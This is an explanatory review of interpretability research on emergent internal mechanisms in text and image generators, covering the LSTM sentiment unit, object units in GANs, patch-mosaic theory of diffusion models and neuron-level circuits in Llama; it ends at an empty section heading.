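# Emergent internal mechanisms in generative networks for language and for images

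## What an emergent mechanism is, and how the two kinds of generator work

A generative network is a neural network trained to produce samples that resemble its training data. The most widely used ones produce text or images. Developers choose an architecture and a training objective, such as predicting the next word of a passage or removing noise from a picture, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's numerical parameters until the network does this well. They don't program in any rules of grammar or list of objects, yet the text is often coherent, and the images often show recognisable things in plausible places. This raises the question of whether the network contains parts that represent the things it describes or depicts.

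Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, ask how a network that generates pictures of churches produces doors, which can appear on its buildings but not on its trees. The network might produce doors only as pixel patterns, or it might contain internal variables that correspond to doors. Those variables might cause the doors or only correlate with them. The same question applies to text generators. An early hint of an answer came in 2017, when a network trained only to predict the next character of product reviews turned out to have a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable (Wyse, 2019, *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks*).

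Coherent output does not by itself show how a network is organised inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw exactly the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so it encodes a single image, and every unit inside it can also be displayed as an image. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search called Picbreeder, the other from ordinary gradient training on the finished skull. The evolved network built the picture from fairly clean, reusable pieces. In the trained one, related information was scattered across disconnected pieces, and pieces that should have been independent interfered with each other. The comparison establishes that networks with identical outputs can have very different internals, but it is weak evidence about large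 generators because these are toy networks and the work is a position paper.

### Layers, units, activations and attention heads

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations, the numbers each layer outputs, vary with the input. Claims about a network's internal parts may concern weights or activations. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) uses the word "representation" only for activations.

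A unit is one neuron or, in a convolutional layer, one channel. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a channel, which is a map with one number per location. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents some property. It may or may not line up with a single unit.

Most current language models, and a growing share of image generators, are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector of numbers for each position in its input, and attention heads move information between positions. A head computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head multiplies that position's query with the key at every position, scales the results and turns them into weights that sum to one (the softmax function). Its output at that position is the weighted average of the values.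 Each layer adds the combined output of its heads to the vector already at the position, so later layers receive both the old content and the new. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a network with 768 numbers at each position and 12 heads in each layer, each working with 64 numbers.

### How each family produces a sample

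An autoregressive language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The probability of a whole text is the product p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. To generate text, the program picks a token from the predicted distribution, appends it and feeds the longer text back into the model. In a transformer, a causal mask sets the attention weights for later positions to zero, so no position receives information from the text that follows it. Diffusion language models instead start from masked text and fill in the gaps over several steps, without a fixed left-to-right order. Vision-language models take both images and text as input but produce text.

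Training a generative adversarial network, or GAN, involves two networks. The generator turns a random vector z into an image, the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. After training, only the generator is needed to produce images. Bau and colleagues describe it in two stages. The early layers turn z into intermediate activations r, and the later layers turn r into the image. Since r determines the whole image, it must contain the information that a door is present if a door is visible. This doesn't establish how the network encodes that information, or in particular whether a small set of units encodes the door while the rest have little to do with it.

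Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. During training, the network receives a real image whose values have been shrunk slightly and mixed with random noise, and it learns to estimate the clean image or, equivalently, the noise. Training covers every noise level, from almost none to so much that nothing of the image is left. Generation starts from pure noise and, over many steps, moves the picture a little toward the network's current estimate of the clean image. The network is often a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image through several layers and enlarges it again, with skip connections that carry detail directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Many recent systems, called diffusion transformers, use a transformer instead.

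A perfect denoiser could only reproduce its training images, as Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. With a finite training set, the best possible estimate of the clean image is an average of the training images, each weighted by the probability that the noisy image came from it. Following that estimate moves the noisy image towards the most likely training image, which makes that training image even more likely at the next step, and the process ends on an exact copy. Anything original in the output must therefore come from the network's failure to learn the best possible estimate.

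For small, purely convolutional networks, Kamb and Ganguli traced the failure to two constraints that come with convolution. These are locality, meaning that a pixel's update depends only on its neighbourhood, and equivariance, meaning that the network treats a patch the same way wherever it sits in the image. They worked out a formula for the best denoiser that obeys both constraints. It needs no training. At each pixel, it compares the surrounding patch with patches of the training images and moves towards the close matches. After they calibrated one quantity, the size of the neighbourhood over time, formulas of this kind predicted the individual outputs of trained networks with a median r² (the share of variation explained) between 0.94 and 0.96 on four sets of small images, including handwritten digits and faces. The generated images are mosaics of training patches that agree where they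 meet, and no part of the formula represents a face or a shirt.

For this class of network, the answer to the opening question may well be no. The result holds only partly for larger systems. When Kamb and Ganguli applied the formula to U-Nets with attention layers, the median r² fell to 0.77 on one of the four sets, and they suggest that attention forms coherent objects from the mosaic. The lower fit allows for object parts but does not prove that there are any.

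### Why the families are hard to compare

| | Autoregressive language model | GAN | Diffusion image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A prompt or a start marker | A random vector | An image of pure noise |
| Order of generation | One token after another, with no revision | The whole image in one pass | The whole image, refined over many steps |
| Data | Discrete tokens | Continuous pixel values | Continuous pixel values, or a compressed version of them |
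| Text prompt | Part of the same sequence as the output | Usually none | Enters through a separate text encoder |
| Address of an activation | Layer and token position | Layer and image location | Layer, image location and time step |

The difference in the bottom row causes the most practical trouble. In a GAN, the vector z determines the entire image, so it is the obvious place to start looking for where a property is determined. Schaerf examined the candidates for such a place in diffusion models (the starting noise, the text representation, the compressed image and the layers of the denoiser) and found none that determines the output alone. Even the narrowest layer of a U-Net doesn't, because skip connections carry information around it.

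Schaerf generated two images in parallel and, at every time step, inserted one image's activations at a given layer into the generation of the other, repeating this for each layer. In nearly every model, some layers governed layout, others content, and others colours and surface detail. The most important layers were late in the encoder (the shrinking half) in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, around the bottleneck and early in the decoder in Stable Diffusion XL, and entirely in the decoder in Kandinsky. Since these locations vary so much between image generators of one family, a match by depth between an image generator and a language model means little.

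Text prompts make it harder to tell whether an image generator developed a concept itself. Text-to-image diffusion models typically pass the prompt through a pretrained, frozen language or vision-language encoder, such as T5 or CLIP. The encoder's output influences the image through cross-attention, in which queries come from image locations, and keys and values come from the encoded words of the prompt. A direction that represents "dog" inside such a system may therefore have developed in the image generator or come from the encoder, which had already learned from text. This ambiguity does not arise in a GAN without a prompt.

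Discrete and continuous outputs also call for different measurements. A researcher who intervenes on a language model can directly measure how much the probability of a given word has changed. With an image generator, a person or another model has to judge whether the picture still contains, for example, a tree. Bau and colleagues used a second network that labels each pixel by object class, so that network's errors affect their results.

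### Three senses of "emergent"

The word has several meanings in this literature, and authors do not always say which one they intend.

The broadest sense of "emergent" is "not specified by the training objective". Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, define emergence as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". In their history of the field, each generation of methods left more to training. In early machine learning, models learned how to solve a task from examples, but experts still designed the features, such as edge descriptors for images. In deep learning, models learned the features too. In large language models, even general abilities came from training, such as picking up a task from a description in the prompt.

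Another sense of "emergent" concerns abruptness. Wei and colleagues gave a definition in 2022, which the review *Emergence* (2025) quotes: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In three-digit addition, a standard example, accuracy was 1 per cent in a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or come from the choice of metric. Either way, the definition concerns only test scores at different model sizes, not what is inside the network.

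The most demanding sense comes from the study of complex systems, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to reserve the word for it. Their model case is a fluid. Nobody needs the position of every molecule to predict how water flows, because a few bulk quantities suffice, and once these are known the molecular detail adds nothing of use. A system shows emergence, on this view, when it permits such a shorter description, which predicts its behaviour and screens off the lower level. For a language model the lower level consists of weights and activations, and a claim of emergence has to name the internal variables that replace them. The authors list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

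- a new internal organisation that comes with greater size;
- a rapid change resembling a phase transition;
- compressed internal representations that the system exploits;
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
- use of what one task taught on other tasks.

By this standard, Krakauer and colleagues find the evidence for language models provocative but incomplete. They also object to the broad sense. A quartz crystal produces a voltage under pressure although nobody designed or trained it to. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on enormous amounts of structured text, with every parameter adjusted individually, so calling the outcome emergent may add nothing to calling it learned.

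*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2025) also starts from complex systems but defines emergence more loosely, as behaviour of the whole system that is hard to predict from the dynamics of its components. Its running example is copying, where a model repeats a name or phrase from its input. Engineers had once built a dedicated copying mechanism into summarisation networks. The transformer's designers did not include one, and they chose attention largely for efficiency, but researchers later discovered that trained transformers copy anyway.

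The two definitions can give opposite results. Suppose somebody works out exactly how copying arises from a handful of attention heads. Copying is then no longer hard to predict from the components, so it becomes less emergent in the sense of Holtzman and colleagues. For Krakauer and colleagues, the same discovery would strengthen the case for emergence, because it supplies the compact description they require. Holtzman and colleagues also advise describing what a model does before explaining how it does it. This advice holds under any definition, because an internal part explains nothing in particular unless it is linked to a behaviour. They treat a behaviour as a rule that predicts some aspect of the output from the input, such as the probability that the image for a given prompt contains a dog. They value a rule by how much information it gives about the output relative to the rule's length.

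The broad sense of "emergent" is the most workable for comparing internal parts across text and image networks. In this sense, an emergent mechanism is an internal part that the network uses to produce its output and that developed during training without being specified. It may form abruptly or gradually. The complex-systems standard is too strict to use as a requirement, since hardly any known mechanism clearly meets it, but it remains a good description of a complete explanation. The objection from Krakauer and colleagues does apply to the broad sense. Almost everything in a trained network is unspecified, so calling a mechanism emergent conveys little unless the tests it has passed are also described.

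### Five tests for a proposed mechanism

1. Nobody labelled the structure in the training data.
2. The structure is absent from an untrained control, that is, from a randomly initialised network of the same architecture under the same measurement.
3. Intervening on the structure changes the output as its supposed role predicts.
4. The structure plays the same role on inputs that had no part in finding it.
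5. The architecture alone does not force the structure to appear.

The labelling test is easiest to apply to a GAN trained on photographs alone. Bau and colleagues used labels for 336 object classes only in the separate network that measured the results, and the generator never received them. The test is harder to apply to text-to-image models, because a caption with the word "dog" is close to a label for dogs but gives no information about how far each pixel is from the camera. The same model can therefore pass the test for one property and fail it for another.

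In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show why an untrained control matters. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, on language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They then had a language model describe each feature and scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings the scores for random and trained networks were similar, most of all in the larger models. The features did differ in later layers, where those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, while those from random networks still responded to only one or a few.

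So a feature with a neat description may reflect regularities of the text that survive a pass through random layers. Sparse autoencoders do find some learned structure, though. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for the method, autoencoders on a trained model with a billion parameters clearly outperformed those on its random counterpart on most measures that use labelled concepts. Because the result depends on the measure, there is good reason to run the random-model control each time.

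The intervention test separates parts that the network uses from parts that merely correlate with the output. Bau and colleagues set a group of units to zero at chosen locations (ablation), or force them to a high constant value (insertion), and let the later layers finish the image. The units' average causal effect on trees, for example, is the average amount of tree in the images after insertion minus the average amount after ablation. Reading a property off the activations is much weaker evidence, because the activations determine the image and so must contain the information in some form. A good result is also specific, so ablating the tree units should remove trees without removing buildings. Kumar and colleagues describe a hypothetical image generator that lacks this specificity, in which the units that change hair colour also alter the foliage behind the head.

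If, as they hypothesize, training splits one concept into several disconnected copies, each for its own context, then a part of the network that a researcher finds with one set of prompts may do nothing with another. For example, the network may use different machinery for arithmetic in a calculus problem than in a physics problem. How common this is in large generators is unknown, but Krakauer and colleagues note that several abilities researchers had announced as emergent in language models later proved narrow or fragile.

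Token position is a clear case of a structure that the architecture supplies. Chi and colleagues fed random vectors to a transformer with random weights and no position signal in its input. A small classifier could still estimate each token's position from the activations, because of the causal mask. With random weights, a head spreads its attention almost evenly, so the output at position m is an average of the first m vectors. Its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so the spread of the numbers reveals the position. Without the mask, every position averages over the whole sequence and the signal disappears. After full training, the effect persisted in the lowest layer and weakened higher up. A parallel in image work is style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of a given painting by matching statistics of a network's activations. Wyse reports that a shallow network with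 random weights does this about as convincingly as a trained one.

An untrained control detects both of these cases, but not every structure that the architecture imposes. The patch mosaics of Kamb and Ganguli appear only after training, since a random network produces no digits or faces, but locality, equivariance and the training images are enough to predict them. To detect this dependence on architecture, a researcher has to change the architecture while holding the data fixed. Levine and Weiss (2026) did so in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, using U-Nets trained on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The default network, with three pooling (shrinking) stages, produced new and fairly realistic faces. With four stages it mostly copied training images, and with two it produced badly distorted faces. Fewer channels gave blurred faces, and a different treatment of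 the image border made the network insensitive to location.

Levine and Weiss conclude that the output depends on how well the statistics of the data and the locality of the network fit each other, and that neither explains it alone. They can prove what the architecture contributes in the simplest case, a linear denoiser. It always generates a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the mean and covariance of its training data, so two quite different datasets with the same mean and covariance lead to the same output. In realistic networks, the contributions of architecture and data are much harder to separate, and the result of the architecture test will usually be a matter of degree. The evidence that a mechanism is learned is stronger when the mechanism remains after a change of architecture and disappears after a change of data.

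## Single units that track a concept

Some of the earliest evidence that text generators develop internal variables for what they write came from looking at activations one unit at a time. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of two texts, Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux kernel. These were recurrent networks, which read a text one character at a time and carry a list of numbers forward from each character to the next. In the variety they examined most closely, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, each number in the list is a memory cell that changes by the rule

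new value = f × old value + i × g

The network recomputes f, i and g at every character, with f and i between 0 and 1 and g between −1 and 1. While f stays close to 1 and i stays close to 0, the cell keeps its value, however many characters pass. A person can easily choose weights that switch such a cell on at an opening quotation mark and off at the closing one. Karpathy and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training on real text produces anything similar.

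"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" coloured each character of a text according to the value of one cell in the network, to look for patterns. One cell tracked line length. Its value started high at the beginning of a line and fell slowly with each character until the next line break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, code comments or the brackets after an "if", and the values of some rose as the code became more deeply indented.

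The quotation cell tracked a passage about 230 characters long, although training passed errors back through only 100 characters and so gave no signal directly linking quotation marks further apart than that. Karpathy and colleagues suppose that such cells develop on short passages and then also work on longer ones.

Inspecting cells this way shows only that a cell's value correlates with some property of the text. A comparison with a simpler model, which predicts each character from only the previous 20, gives indirect evidence that the LSTM uses such information. The LSTM did better on special characters that depend on older context, so the network as a whole uses distant text. However, the comparison can't establish that these particular cells supply that information.

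### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported a unit with a more abstract role in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read the reviews byte by byte, which for English mostly means character by character, and was trained only to predict the next byte, without sentiment labels.

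Radford and colleagues tested what the network had learned by feeding it labelled reviews, recording the value of all 4,096 units after the last character, and training a linear classifier to predict the label from these values. With little labelled data, the classifier worked best with a penalty that pushes its weights towards zero unless an input helps, which hinted that most units were irrelevant. One unit's weight stood out from the rest. On film reviews from IMDB, this unit's final values fell into two well-separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off between the groups classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

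They also fixed the unit's value while the network wrote new reviews. At +1, the samples were favourable ("Best hammock ever!"). At −1, the samples were mostly complaints ("A waste of time and money"), though some contained positive sentences. Radford and colleagues suggest that this praise reflects the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

The intervention is the only evidence in their paper that the network uses the unit to produce text, and it is fairly weak. They printed a handful of random samples and did not score the sentiment of a larger set. They also did not report the effect of holding another unit at an extreme value, so there is no baseline.

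The unit's usefulness also depended on the training data. On a large set of Yelp reviews, accuracy with the full representation levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and using ten thousand times more labelled data added little more than one percentage point. Radford and colleagues point out that business reviews cover topics such as hospitality and location, which product reviews rarely mention.

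"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" suggests two reasons why this information might settle in a single unit, but tests neither. The first is that sentiment helps predict the rest of a review, so training rewards any variable that tracks it. The second is that an LSTM applies the factors f and i to each memory cell separately, which may encourage the network to align its variables with individual units.

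### What a classifier loses without the sentiment unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, disputed the claim that one unit holds nearly all the information about sentiment. They trained their own copy of the network and found a sentiment unit there too, with the opposite sign, so the unit was not an accident of one training run. For their main test, they trained classifiers on different sets of units from the original network. The table gives the percentage of reviews classified correctly.

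| Inputs to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and accuracy on the Stanford dataset rose slightly. The other units therefore carry enough information about sentiment to replace it. IMDB, the source of the original comparison, is the most favourable of the four datasets for the single unit. On the other three, which contain shorter texts, the unit alone is about three points less accurate than all the units together.

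Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford set, each using 100 units drawn at random. Most did better than the sentiment unit alone. Donnelly and Roegiest take this as evidence against the unit's importance, but it also shows how concentrated the information is, since one unit comes close to matching a random hundred. A few other individual units did about as well as the sentiment unit, though many were poor predictors.

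The units' final values depend heavily on the most recent words, as Donnelly and Roegiest showed by appending the word "Wonderful" to each test example in the Stanford set. Accuracy with all units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, close to chance. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one added word barely changed accuracy, but ten reduced it to 50.30 per cent. The added words had little effect when the classifier received each unit's average value over the whole text instead of its final value. These results fit Radford and colleagues' description of the sentiment unit as a running estimate of local sentiment.

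In their reanalysis, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit only from the classifier's inputs, so the network still ran with it. Since every cell in an LSTM can influence the others at the next character, some of the information in the remaining units may have come from the sentiment unit. Their result shows that a classifier can find sentiment in many units, but it does not contradict the finding that changing this one unit changes the generated text.

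### Object units in an image generator

In an image generator, researchers can ask where a unit is active as well as when. Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, a family of generators from 2018, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene such as churches, kitchens or bedrooms. Their procedure begins by matching units with objects:

1. Generate an image and record the map of one unit.
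2. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and mark every pixel where it exceeds a threshold.
3. Run the segmentation network on the image and mark every pixel that it labels as, for example, tree.
4. Measure how well the two marked areas agree over many images.

The measure of agreement is the intersection over union, or IoU. It divides the area that both marks share by the area that at least one of them covers:

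IoU = (unit on and object present) / (unit on or object present)

Suppose a unit is on in 400 pixels, trees cover 500 pixels, and 300 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 400 + 500 − 300 = 600 pixels. The score is the shared area divided by this combined area, or 300 / 600 = 0.5. Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For each unit and class, Bau and colleagues use separate images to choose the threshold above which the unit counts as on. They choose it so that the area where the unit is on gives as much information as possible about where the object is.

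In a generator of dining-room images, one unit matched tables with a score of 0.34. The tables differed in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, so no simple pattern of pixels explains the match. In the same layer, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in one layer of a living-room generator, 65 of 512 matched sofas. Some units specialised in parts of objects or people, such as the separate units for a person's head and body in a conference-room generator.

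These counts depend on a lenient cut-off. Bau and colleagues count a unit as matching a class if its score exceeds 0.05 and more than 75 per cent of pixels agree. Two areas of 500 pixels each exceed 0.05 if they share just 48 pixels. The table unit scores well above this, but many of the counted units match their class much more loosely.

Object units appeared mainly in the middle of the network. In a generator of living-room images with 14 convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer matched an object, apart from two that tended to respond to the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and their parts. From layer 10 onwards, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. The number of object units and their average score also rose during training. This is evidence that training produces them, although it is not quite equivalent to the untrained control described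 earlier.

Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels against human ones. They showed people the images on which each of 512 living-room units was most active, and for 201 units at least half of the descriptions agreed. The automatic method had a confident label for 154 of these units, and most raters judged 149 of those labels accurate. In one failure, people labeled a unit "sofa" because sofas dominated its 20 strongest images, but over 1,000 images it was active mostly on ceilings. The same error can occur whenever researchers name a unit after its most striking examples, as they also do with cells in text models.

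The automatic method can also miss or mislabel what a unit responds to. One unit responded consistently to white bars at the top and bottom of the image, but the segmentation network had no label for them. On an older GAN with less realistic output, the segmentation network misclassified distorted bedrooms and assigned labels such as "sky" to some units.

### Removing and inserting objects

A good match does not show that a unit causes the object to appear. To test this, Bau and colleagues used the insertions and ablations described earlier. As a formula, the average causal effect of a set of units U on an object class c is

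δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

Here x_i is the image after insertion, x_a is the image after ablation, s_c marks the pixels that show class c, and E is the average over images and locations. Dividing the effect by the average amount of c in unaltered images allows rare classes to be compared with common ones. If trees cover 20 per cent of the picture on average in unaltered images, 30 per cent after insertion and 5 per cent after ablation, the effect is 0.25, or 1.25 after the division. Insertion sets each unit to a constant, which is its average value at places where the object appears.

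Objects usually depended on more than one unit, so Bau and colleagues had to search for sets of units. They couldn't try every set, because there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. Instead, they gave each unit a number between 0 (leave alone) and 1 (intervene fully) and adjusted all the numbers together to increase the causal effect, with a penalty to keep the set small. They then kept the 20 units with the highest numbers.

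The results varied by object. In church scenes, ablating more tree units removed more of the trees and left the buildings standing. In conference rooms, ablating 20 of the 512 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were ablated, but tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes, paintings or similar objects replaced the missing windows.

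Bau and colleagues hypothesise that an object resists removal when the generator has learned no alternative to it. Nearly every conference room in the training photographs has chairs, and nearly every bedroom has a window. A simpler possible explanation is that many units contribute to a common object, as with the 65 sofa units, so ablating a fixed number of 20 leaves most of them active. Ablating larger sets would help distinguish these explanations, because only the simpler one predicts that chairs disappear once the set is large enough.

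Some units produced visible artifacts, and a person could pick out 20 such units in about ten minutes by looking at the images on which each unit was most active. The researchers generated 10,000 images that strongly activated these units and compared them with real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the two sets have more similar statistics. Ablating the 20 units reduced the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired image to the original in 72.4 per cent of cases, against 49.9 per cent for the random ablation. The random control makes this one of the clearest results in the paper, but the images were selected for their flaws, so the improvement in an average image would be smaller.

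Bau and colleagues found that the effect of activating door units depended on the surrounding image. They set 20 door units in layer 4 of a generator of church images to the same fixed value at a single location. If the location was on a building, a door appeared whose size, angle and style suited the wall. This worked best where there was already a window or brickwork. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree.

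Bau and colleagues measured how much each later layer changed when they made the same small change to the door units in layer 4. The effect grew from layer to layer until it peaked at layer 12, and in the final layers it was stronger near buildings than near trees or sky. The door units alone are therefore not enough to produce a door, because later layers combine their signal with the surroundings. The paper does not explain how those layers cancel the signal in the sky.

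### A value along a text and a map over an image

A unit in an LSTM has one value for each character, and a unit in a GAN has one value for each location. The quotation cell and the table unit are therefore similar, since both are on inside a region and off outside it. One could compute an overlap score such as intersection over union (IoU) for the quotation cell by counting characters instead of pixels. Sentiment belongs to a whole passage rather than a region within it, so researchers test the sentiment unit by its classification accuracy, which is not comparable with an overlap score.

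The architecture also determines how far the effects of an intervention spread. In an LSTM, a change at one character can affect all the text that follows, so holding one unit's value fixed can change the tone of a whole review. In a convolutional generator, a change at one location affects only nearby locations, so the result depends on where the researcher makes it. Convolution also applies the same filters at every location, which partly explains why a unit that has learned during training to respond to tables can do so anywhere in the image.

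Radford and colleagues report a single unit, while Bau and colleagues report sets of units. The difference probably comes partly from their methods. Radford and colleagues used a penalty that favours few non-zero weights, which tends to leave weight on only one of several correlated inputs, and Donnelly and Roegiest found other units that carry sentiment. Bau and colleagues set out to find groups of 20 units. The number of units in a published result is therefore weak evidence about how many units the network uses.

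The causal evidence is stronger for images. Bau and colleagues measured the effect of their ablations over 1,000 generated images and used a random baseline for the artifact units. The only causal evidence for the sentiment unit is the printed samples. Later work on text has partly filled this gap, but for directions in activation space, which need not coincide with any one unit. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2023) reports that a single direction captures most of the information about sentiment across a range of language models, and that intervening on this direction has the expected effects.

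### Text-model neurons that respond to images

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) applied the image researchers' methods to a text generator in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*. They took a transformer trained only on text, left its weights unchanged and connected it to an image encoder through a single linear layer, so that the combined system could write captions. The encoder had been trained on images without captions, so it had not already learned to link pictures with words.

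The linear layer might have done all the translation from image to word, passing something like word vectors to the transformer. To look for translation inside the transformer, Schwettmann and colleagues estimated how much each neuron contributed to the caption, using a linear approximation of its effect on the output. To see which words a neuron makes more likely, they passed its output weights through the matrix that the transformer uses to turn its final vectors into word probabilities. Finally, they plotted the neuron's activation over the image, much as Bau and colleagues had done with GAN units.

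Researchers found neurons that were active on a particular kind of visual content and promoted matching words. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) summarizes these neurons as sitting in the deeper layers, responding systematically to specific visual concepts and having a causal effect on the captions. The conversion into words therefore happens largely inside a network whose own training included no images. Most likely, the neurons already served some related purpose for text, and the linear layer learned to produce vectors that activate them. The result concerns images as input, so it doesn't show that text generators and image generators use similar units to produce their output.

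### Neurons in current language models

Most of these studies selected units that looked meaningful, but many neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that this is only one of several possible causes. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) raises polysemanticity as a problem for neuron-level explanations in computer vision. Such concerns led many researchers to turn from single neurons to learned features, but some work from 2026 suggests that they gave up on neurons too early, at least for language models.

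The argument depends on which numbers one counts as neurons. Besides attention heads, each transformer layer contains a small network called an MLP. It expands the vector at each position into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and projects the result back to the original size. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders used the MLP's output after the projection, which mixes the neurons together. Their own comparison uses the list before the projection.

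One study of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with about 459,000 MLP neurons, tested agreement between subject and verb, as in "The parents are" against "The parent is". The researchers ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, then kept only the top-ranked ones and replaced all the others with their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and replacing only those 200 with their averages removed nearly all of it. Sets of sparse autoencoder features of the same size did no better. Sets chosen from the MLP outputs, after the down-projection, had to be about 100 times as large.

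Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the nonlinear function. Because it acts on each neuron separately, they argue, it favors aligning the network's variables with individual neurons before the projection but not after it. Radford and colleagues had guessed much the same about the separate multiplications in an LSTM. The new result is much stronger evidence that small sets of neurons perform the computation, since it compares the alternatives directly. However, the sentences were short and built from templates, and grammatical number is a simpler property than sentiment.

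Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of neurons without hand-picking tasks. They ran the same size of Llama model on ten million passages, recorded which neurons mattered most for each prediction, and grouped neurons that were repeatedly important together. They then tested the groups on new passages. A group passed on a passage if removing it substantially changed the prediction, and if the prediction survived when they kept the group and removed nearly all other MLP neurons in the same layers. They kept a few neurons, which they call "always on", in every test because these ranked among the most important on more than 20 per cent of passages.

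One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction was "essential", with a probability of 75 per cent. Without the six neurons, it was "crucial", with a probability of 33 per cent. Shilov and colleagues measured such changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. On a random sample of passages ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four of the "always on" neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053.

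Removing any one of the six neurons changed almost nothing. The strongest neuron could do most of the job alone, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 4.56 when all six were removed, but the other five were also enough without it. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. It may help explain the dispute about the sentiment unit, since removing that unit would do little harm if the network used it together with several substitutes. Redundancy varies between groups, however, and in one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

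On 10.3 per cent of new passages, at least one such group of neurons passed the tests for one or more layers, against 3 per cent for a random baseline. Only 3.3 per cent of passages had a group that passed for twelve layers or more. A pass accounts only for what those layers contribute to the prediction. Shilov and colleagues stress that their method misses groups whose neurons act at different positions in the text, so the true share could be higher.

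Most of the small groups of neurons that Shilov and colleagues found concern wording. A language model classified 42.3 per cent of the groups as completing common phrases and 19.5 per cent as suppressing particular words. Groups tied to a topic, such as football, accounted for 9.0 per cent of the groups but only 3.0 per cent of the explained passages. The researchers acknowledge that these labels may be inaccurate, but the results suggest that units for broad concepts such as sentiment are not typical of neurons that work in small groups.

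Some groups of neurons serve a more general purpose. Shilov and colleagues report that Feucht and colleagues, also in 2026, identified 28 neurons in one layer of the same Llama model that carry out addition in base ten. The model uses many of the same neurons for sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours.

### Neurons in a diffusion image model

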